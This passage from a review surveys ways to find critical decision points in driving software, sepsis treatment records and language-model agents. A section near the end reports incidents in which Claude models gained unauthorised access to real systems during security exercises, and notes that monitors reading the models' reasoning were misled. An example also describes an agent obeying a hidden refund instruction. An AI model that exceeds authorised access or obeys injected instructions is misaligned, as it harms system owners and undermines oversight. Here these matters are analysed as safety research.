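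Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided pedestrians on a crosswalk in all 50 cases but hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33. One of the failed cases counted as low risk because the pedestrian started nearly 15 metres away, but the car braked late and weakly. Huang and colleagues had imagined a passenger noticing this gap between crosswalks and other crossing places in a list of critical states.

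The second part sends the car on full laps through traffic that importance sampling has made more dangerous. After about 3,500 laps, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Importance sampling wasn't essential for a car this bad, because ordinary simulated driving would have produced a crash about every 330 miles.

The laps were more valuable for finding faults outside the 14 scenarios. In a small roundabout, another vehicle sometimes edged in at just the position that made Autoware.Universe replan its route and then stop permanently. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, which is direct evidence that searching before deployment can lead to a repair.

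Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a track, using a dummy vehicle and a dummy child on moving platforms. The car passed all ten cases, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

According to one finding, over 90% of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, testers who look only at extreme situations will miss many failures. The first part of the assessment therefore deliberately includes routine situations.

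More recent work tries to find more useful failures. A hostile vehicle can nearly always cause a crash by ramming the car, but testers learn nothing about the car's driving from such a crash. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary on a simulated two-lane road and rewards it for collisions that involve plausible behaviour and a relevant mistake by the tested car. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses maps of the risk around the car to guide learning at every step, since crashes alone are too rare to learn from. With either approach, people must still decide which kinds of situation the simulator should contain.

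### Waymo's record on public roads

Driving on public roads avoids the problem of unrealistic simulators, and Waymo has driven enough miles for its crash rate to be meaningful. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

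An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives the underlying count of 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 64 crashes are enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 25%, which is easily precise enough to establish a difference this large.

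On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

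Waymo's system is more than a reinforcement-learning agent. It combines cameras, radar and laser sensors with driving software, operates only in mapped areas, and has remote staff who can help when a car runs into trouble. The incidents could have started with the sensors, the maps, the driving decisions or the remote support, so they do not test any particular method for finding critical states.

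A low average crash rate can coexist with a repeated failure in one kind of situation. The miles in the independent study were mostly on low-speed city streets, and Waymo started taking passengers on California freeways only in November 2025. A car that drives into a road closure without hitting anything also doesn't add to the crash rate. A failure search that counts only collisions would miss it too, so someone has to define entering a closure as a failure before the search, for example through hazard analysis.

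Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to restrict freeway driving, and Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life* (2026) reports a recall of the software in nearly 4,000 vehicles. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and its cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections. By November everyone involved knew that roadworks were a critical situation, so the remaining problem was with the repair or how it was tested.

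The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. To compare them, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often people drive into closures. The 270 million recorded miles aren't enough for that comparison either. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

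## Evidence from hospital records

Researchers who look for critical states in medicine have to rely on records of the treatments doctors chose, because nobody can replay a patient's illness with random treatments to find out which decisions mattered. Many of them study sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The records are fairly good evidence of which patients are in danger, but much weaker evidence that a different treatment would have saved them.

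### Sepsis as a reinforcement-learning task

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) built a standard version of the task from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

- **State:** the patient's condition over four hours, based on 47 features such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, which gives 716 states including survival and death.
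- **Action:** one of five doses of intravenous fluid combined with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This makes 25 possible treatments.
- **Reward:** 1 if the patient is still alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected return is therefore the probability of survival.

The model's transition probabilities are calculated from counts. If doctors gave a treatment 100 times in one state and 30 of those patients were in a second state four hours later, the probability of that transition is 0.3. A treatment counts as available in a state only if doctors gave it there at least about 20 times. If an agent picks a rarer treatment, the model substitutes a random available one, so the agent can't learn anything about treatments that doctors avoided.

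In this model, the best possible policy saves 88% of patients. The doctors' policy saves 78%, and so does choosing treatments at random. Random choice does this well partly because it picks only from treatments that doctors commonly gave in a given state. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

### States from which no treatment can save the patient

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do. This is stricter than the "dangerous" category in shielding, where every action only has to exceed a risk threshold. As with an unavoidable crash, the critical state comes before the dead end, when some treatments lead to it and others don't.

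Finding the best treatment would require knowing how every alternative turns out, which hospital records can't show. Fatemi and colleagues therefore try to learn which treatments to avoid. If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability λ or more, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, the policy should choose a treatment with an 80% chance of either outcome no more than 20% of the time.

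They train two neural networks to estimate the risks. The first receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. With the sign reversed, its Q-value, Q_D, is the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The second receives +1 when a patient recovers, so its Q-value, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of recovery. The rule then becomes

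π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a).

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments. The first sends 30% of patients into a dead end, and the rest reach a state where even the best care leaves a 10% risk of death. Its Q_D is −(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = −0.37, so a policy may choose it at most 63% of the time. The second treatment is the same except that it sends only 5% of patients into a dead end. Its Q_D is −0.145, so a policy may choose it up to 85.5% of the time.

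The rule is quite permissive. A policy that gives the first treatment as often as the rule allows has an overall risk of death of about 29%, twice the risk of always giving the second. In a dead end, the rule limits the probability of giving each treatment to 0%, which no policy can obey.

If the values were exact, the second network would be redundant, because every patient either dies or recovers, so Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D. Real networks make errors, so Fatemi and colleagues raise a warning only when both networks indicate danger.

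### How early the warnings came

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients from the same database, of whom 1,881 died. They tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors held out of the training data. They gave a treatment a red flag if its Q_D was at most −0.25 and its Q_R at most 0.75, and a state a red flag if the median values across all 25 treatments met the same thresholds.

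The table shows the share of patients with a red flag at different times before the end of their record, which for survivors is discharge from intensive care.

| Hours before the end | State flagged: died | State flagged: survived | Treatment flagged: died | Treatment flagged: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
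| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The method raised few false alarms at these times, but it missed most of the deaths. Four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag. Looser yellow flags covered another 18% of them.

The low false-alarm rates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from comparing patients who are about to die with patients who are almost well enough to leave intensive care. Telling the two groups apart is harder when both are very ill. Fatemi and colleagues looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, and 77 of them survived, so a first flag is a sign of danger but not proof of a dead end. Long-lasting flags were more informative. About 33% of non-survivors stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared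 with 0.5% of survivors.

The thresholds help explain why patients recovered after a flag. A true dead end has a Q_D of −1 for every treatment, but a red flag needs only −0.25. The networks also trained on extra copies of the last step before death, so their outputs aren't reliable probabilities.

Fatemi and colleagues used the median because estimates for rarely used treatments can be far off, but this creates another problem. If only one of the 25 treatments would save the patient, the median makes a critical state look like a dead end. The warning would be most harmful if doctors took it as a reason to give up. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the flags to deny patients treatment.

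### Focusing on the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, revised the method to give earlier warnings. Their networks estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. The software then calculates the *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. They also added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data.

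On 6,188 patients from a newer version of the database, the revised method raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random non-survivor as higher risk than a random survivor, was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original method and 0.5 for chance. These figures are based on whether a patient was flagged at any point in the stay, which is a harder test than comparing patients just before death or discharge.

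The risk measure probably explains little of the improvement in AUC. Each patient's return is either −1 or 0, so if the risk of death is 20%, 40% of the worst half of outcomes are deaths. With perfect estimates, this raises the risk estimates without changing how patients rank, except that very high risks all become 100%. The effect is much the same as lowering the alarm threshold, which fits the finding that warnings also came earlier for patients who survived.

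The higher AUC must then come mainly from better estimates. Adding the penalty to the original method raised its AUC to 0.77, as did switching to distributions without the penalty. Killian and colleagues acknowledge that more cautious settings cause more false alarms, and they make no claims about whether the treatments caused the outcomes.

### Checking sepsis policies with COOL-MC

Formal verification can reveal properties of a treatment policy that its average score doesn't show. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied it to the ICU-Sepsis model. The COOL-MC tool combines a model checker, which calculates exact probabilities, with methods for explaining a neural network. Gross added a starting state from which patients move to the other states in the proportions seen at admission, bringing the total to 717 states.

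The first step was to calculate the best and worst results any policy could achieve in the model. A "high" value here means one in the top quarter.

| Outcome | Most favourable policy | Least favourable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survives | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| Patient survives without ever having a high organ-failure score | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| Patient has high organ failure and high lactate at the same time | 20.5% | 41.5% |

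Under any policy, at least 44% of patients would reach a high organ-failure score and at least 53% would reach low blood pressure. Gross describes the organ dysfunction and low blood pressure as largely unavoidable. But these figures include patients who arrive in that condition, so they don't measure how many deteriorate in hospital.

Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments. It first learned to copy the optimal policy, and during further training a shield replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. Unsurprisingly after this training, the final policy matched the best possible survival rate of 87.5%. It gave no treatment in 32% of states, and about 22% of patients survived without receiving any. Over half of patients received the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point.

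Gross removed features from the network one at a time and recalculated survival to see which mattered. Removing the previous four hours' fluid dose lowered survival the most. Gross also shuffled the values of one feature across states and checked whether the chosen treatment changed. By this test, the previous fluid dose was the most important feature in 93.4% of states.

Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition, and might fail with other patients. This is a useful warning that the survival rate alone would not have revealed. But the network only had to tell about 700 fixed patient descriptions apart, and it may have used the previous dose mainly to identify them. Shuffling also creates patients who don't exist, much like the altered pictures in tests of saliency maps. Testing the policy on real patients whose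 previous dose doesn't fit their condition would help decide between these explanations.

The probabilities are exact only for the model, which may be based on little data. Suppose ten treatments each save 80% of patients, and doctors have tried each one 20 times. The treatment with the best record will, on average, appear to save about 93% because of luck. An optimal policy picks the treatments that look best, so its calculated survival rate is probably too high.

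### When sicker patients get different treatment

More records would reduce that error, but they would not remove *confounding*, which occurs when something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but 50 of them look much sicker to an experienced doctor. The sicker patients have a 50% risk of death and the others 10%, whichever dose they receive. Doctors give a high dose to 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others.

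On average, 21 of the 50 patients on the high dose die (42%), compared with 9 of the 50 on the low dose (18%). A network trained on these records would estimate that the high dose more than doubles the risk of death, although the dose has no effect. The network could still predict accurately who will die.

Fatemi and colleagues found that four to eight hours before the first flag, patients' estimated values changed direction and doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments they gave also had worse estimated values than the safest fifth of the options. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that better treatments were available. Confounding could also explain this pattern, if doctors saw patients deteriorating and responded with treatments that mostly very ill patients receive.

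They reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores and estimated values before the flag, so the two groups were not inherently different. The similar values are weak evidence, because the comparison lines patients up at the moment their values first cross a threshold. The organ-failure scores are better evidence, but they don't include everything a doctor notices.

Decisions to stop treatment also complicate the evidence. Fatemi and colleagues count the end of a non-survivor's record as death, even if the record ends because doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. They publish extracts from three patients' notes, and in all three, families or staff discussed a move to comfort care. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, that condition will look like a dead end in the records even if some of those patients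 could have recovered.

### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from records of treatment under the old one. A common method is importance sampling, which also corrects crash rates in driving tests. It gives a patient's result more weight if the new policy would have been likely to choose the treatments that patient received. If the new policy always picks one treatment, a single disagreement with the doctors reduces the patient's weight to zero. With 80% agreement at each decision, only about 2% of patients still count after 18 decisions, which take three days if decisions are made every four hours.

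COOL-MC avoids this problem by calculating survival from the model, but the model comes from the same kind of records, so any confounding in them remains.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of this kind. It used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on the records of 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with the doctors' 0.37.

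The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole difference if it were linked to both following the rule and dying by a ratio of about 1.46. Links of that size are plausible in intensive care, and the data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. They say the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review, nevertheless describes the study as a prospective trial.

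### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial published in October 2026 tested the general direction of the rule's advice. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 patients, and Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports that they were treated at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The trial compared two strategies, which recommended starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After 28 days, 31.8% of patients had died under the earlier strategy and 33.0% under the later one, and the researchers concluded that starting earlier did not reduce deaths.

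This weakens the case for the learned rule without refuting it. Among the patients whose treatment the strategies were most likely to affect, 68% received vasopressin under the earlier strategy and 43% under the later one, so many patients in the two groups were treated alike. If the groups were about equal in size, the trial also can't rule out a benefit of up to roughly four percentage points. Both strategies used a fixed threshold, while the learned rule takes the patient's overall condition into account and might identify those who benefit, but only a trial of the rule itself could show that it does.

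Another trial, ARISE FLUIDS, suggests that the choice between fluids and vasopressors may matter less than the ICU-Sepsis model implies. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients with early sepsis to more fluids or earlier vasopressors. Both groups had a mean or median of 76 days alive and out of hospital, according to Sensible Medicine's *For Hospital Medicine, the Answer Should Always be*.

The best and worst policies in the model differ by 24 percentage points in survival. The trial compared two sensible strategies, so it doesn't show how much harm a bad one would do. The two strategies could also have equal average outcomes even if the choice between them is decisive in a few states.

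Warnings could still help even if nobody knows the best treatment, provided doctors see the patient sooner as a result. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a prospective study of TREWS, a system that warns doctors about possible sepsis but doesn't recommend doses. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But doctors chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Introducing the alerts in randomly chosen wards first would give a fairer comparison.

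## Decisive steps in language-model agents

Anyone with access to a language model can copy the text of a finished run up to some step and let the model continue from there many times. This makes it possible to measure which steps mattered. Listing such steps before deployment is much harder, and several serious failures disclosed in 2026 happened in a kind of situation nobody had thought to test.

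### Text as the state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems. The state is all the text so far: the instructions, the model's reasoning, and the results of any tool use, such as web searches. The policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can treat either the next token or a larger unit, such as a sentence of reasoning or a tool call, as the action.

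The sepsis model had 716 states. A language-model agent's state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of just ten tokens. The text gets longer with every step, so an agent never returns to an earlier state within a run. Nobody can write a world model that covers everything a web page might contain. Developers can only list in advance the kinds of situation they think of, such as "the agent is about to delete files".

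Measuring criticality with uniformly random actions doesn't work for language-model agents. A random token is nearly always gibberish, so almost every step would look critical. Researchers instead replace a step with an alternative the model could plausibly have written. They also have to look far ahead, because an agent can fail without any error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

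### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult maths problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. The procedure for each sentence was:

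1. Cut the text just before the sentence, let the model continue to a final answer, and repeat this 100 times.
2. Do the same with the text cut just after the sentence.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

importance = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)), summed over the answers a,

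where p is the distribution after a different sentence and q the distribution after the original one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% of the time after the original sentence but only 30% of the time after a different one, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. If the sentence makes no difference, it is 0. The formula has no sign for good or bad, so a sentence that rescues the solution can score as high as one that ruins it.

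One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. An older test, which stops the model and forces an immediate answer, missed this turning point because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

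Across all 20 solutions, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that calculated something. The older test ranked calculations highest. Both results make sense because the calculation produces the answer, but the plan has usually already determined which calculation the model does.

Bogdan and colleagues checked their resampling results by blocking the model's access to one sentence at a time and measuring how much later sentences changed. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They attribute this partly to noise and to resampling also capturing indirect effects. They call the work preliminary and say it doesn't fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the same result, a problem StateMask shares.

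For safety work, the main weakness is that the alternatives come from the model itself. If the model makes the same mistake 99% of the time, 100 continuations contain about one alternative to compare it with. Choosing problems that the model sometimes solves avoids this, but a reviewer would also want to find the mistakes the model always makes. The method also takes a lot of compute. A solution of average length needs about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each is half as long as the original.

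### Tokens with high entropy

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for important steps at the level of single tokens. They had a model write over a million tokens while solving competition maths problems and calculated the entropy of its choice at each token. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were typically words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning. The low-entropy ones were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas.

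They then trained models by reinforcement learning in two ways, either learning from all tokens or ignoring all but the 20% with the highest entropy. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model size | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average of six tests, all tokens | Average of six tests, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14 billion | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
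| 32 billion | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy gave much worse results. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year, so the largest model's 11-point gain amounts to about three more problems solved. All three models belong to the Qwen family. A test on a Llama model pointed the same way, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues find it less convincing.

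This looks like the opposite of the rule that Huang and colleagues used, in which *low* entropy marks a critical state. That rule depends on training with an entropy bonus, whereas a language model's entropy is low at most tokens because spelling, grammar and memorised text make them nearly certain, whether or not anything depends on them. The remaining uncertainty is concentrated where the text could reasonably go in several directions.

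The two rules also have different purposes. Huang and colleagues wanted to find where a trained agent already acts as if its choice matters, while Wang and colleagues wanted to find where training can still change the model. When a model picks a token that had probability p, the training update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. For the same reward, a token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets an update 500 times as large as one with a probability of 0.999. An agent that has learned well to brake at red lights has low entropy there and little left to learn, although the choice matters a great deal.

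Developers could try to make the older rule work for language models by adding an entropy bonus, but Wang and colleagues argue that this would disrupt the many tokens that should be nearly certain.

High entropy is still a poor indicator of dangerous actions. A model may give "but" and "however" similar probabilities when the choice doesn't matter. If it is 99.9% certain to type a command that wipes a disk, the entropy at that token is about 0.008, which is lower than at least half of all tokens. Entropy can help direct training towards steps where the model is uncertain, but it will miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

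### Which step caused the failure?

Research on *failure attribution* starts from a run that has already failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The task in their benchmark, Who&When, is to find the *decisive error*, which is the earliest step at which replacing the agent's mistake with a correct action would have turned failure into success. This definition avoids a weakness of true criticality, which is low when the agent's own choice is the mistake, but applying it requires knowing what the correct action would have been.

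Three experts labelled the logs by judgement, which took 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o look for the error in each log by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, each achieved with a different method. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

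Later methods help the judge by narrowing down the candidates:

- EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, present, traces which steps used information from earlier ones and looks for loops in which agents make no progress. It picks up to four candidates and asks a language model whether correcting each would have saved the run.
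- DuoTrace, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, learns what successful runs look like. It passes on only the 20% of steps that look most unusual, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls.
- ReCast, from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, feeds the log to a language model and trains a small network to find the error from the model's internal activity.

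The table shows their accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. One contains logs from a hand-built system, and the other contains shorter logs from automatically generated systems.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
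| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DuoTrace with the CORRECT judge | 72.4% | 31.0% | 72.2% | 58.7% |
| ReCast | – | 33.3% | – | 45.4% |

Across both parts, DuoTrace with CORRECT identified the agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 50.0%. This is a big improvement in just over a year, but a developer who relied on it would still look at the wrong step half the time. Newer models alone don't solve the problem. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests.

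Much higher scores come from easier tests. ReCast reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of failures with deliberately inserted errors, after training on other examples from the same benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. This rule uses none of the log's contents, yet no real method came close. Accuracy figures therefore mean little unless they are compared with the score of a simple rule like this.

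Language-model judges often name the right agent but the wrong step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested two models on finding inserted errors. With the benchmark's own instructions, GPT-4.1 named the right agent every time but the right step in only 51% of cases. With simpler instructions, most wrong answers from both models were steps *after* the error. EDGE made a similar mistake in Pong when it flagged the moment the ball went past the paddle. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues it. A judge may blame the refund, but the decision came one step earlier. The paper recommends changing a step and rerunning the agent to see whether the outcome changes, whereas EMFA only has a language model predict the result.

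The labels are uncertain as well. *DoVer* (2025) found that one log may contain several attempts at a task, each with its own decisive error, and that uncertain labels account for much of the apparent inaccuracy. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects labels from several experts for each of its 289 logs, without reducing them to a single answer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activity can reveal an error that the model doesn't name when asked. ReCast's results fit this idea. It used the internal activity of a Qwen model to find the decisive step in 33.3% of the hand-built logs, while the same model found it in 17.2% when asked about each step in turn. But ReCast also learned from about 1,500 labelled failures, which could explain the difference.

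Attribution can still help before the next deployment, because developers can turn recorded errors into tests for the new version. For this purpose, patterns across many logs are more reliable than the attribution for any single log. Even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures. But attribution can't identify a kind of failure that has never happened.

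### Misjudging what is at stake

Whether an action is critical can depend on a fact missing from the text the agent reads. Breaking into a computer is harmless in a simulated exercise but seriously harmful on the real internet, and the two situations may look much alike to the agent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

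The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed the tool results from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but rarely did so in the middle of the task.

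Anthropic then resampled the run from chosen points with edited evidence, much as Bogdan and colleagues resampled reasoning. Just before the model committed to a harmful plan, stronger evidence that the target was real led it to write that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. A warning system that relied on the model's stated doubts would have detected the increase in doubt, even though the doubts didn't make the model safer.

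The timing of a reminder also mattered. Without a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder.

A second model, an internal research model, did stop by itself after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. A reviewer who saw only the original log would have concluded that the model handles this situation well.

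Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to proceed. Testing only whether models can tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this problem.

Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but the tests missed this critical state because nobody had imagined a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test. When it recreated the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated. That was true in the recreation, so the test doesn't show what they would do on the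 real internet.

The models' explanations misled both people and software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases in July. The company later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

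### Reading internal activity

Researchers can compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into a paragraph of ordinary text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of them (19%) the translation indicated that the environment was real. A separate tool, which measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word, detected slightly more signs of uncertainty in such passages than in comparable text.

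Anthropic describes this evidence as only weakly suggestive, partly because the translations can contain things that aren't in the model's activity. A translation in which the model was "building a justification for continuing" might have revealed a hidden motive or merely described the argument the model was writing. Interpreting the 19% also requires knowing how often the tool reports a real environment when the environment is simulated. Saliency maps had the same problem, because a plausible picture was weak evidence until somebody tested it.

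Even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe as the four it already knew about. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 481,000 false alarms in a search of that size.

Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools on a concept as meaningful evidence that the concept was present in the model's activity. But it finds the tools hard to interpret with confidence and calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own. It still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though written reasoning misled people in July. The tools could supplement a monitor that reads only the written reasoning, because they may detect doubts that the reasoning leaves out, but developers first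 need to measure how often the tools indicate doubts that the model didn't have.

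## Explanations in safety cases and hazard analysis

Someone has to decide whether the tests, failure searches and lists of critical states together justify deploying an agent. In nuclear power and some other industries where accidents can kill people, developers set out the argument for deployment in a safety case. The safety cases and hazard analyses proposed for reinforcement learning depend heavily on knowing which states are hazardous but make little use of explanations.

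### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a safety case as a justification of a system's safety for a given application in a defined operating environment. The case starts with a top claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse". An argument then breaks this claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until evidence, such as a test result or a calculation, directly supports each one.

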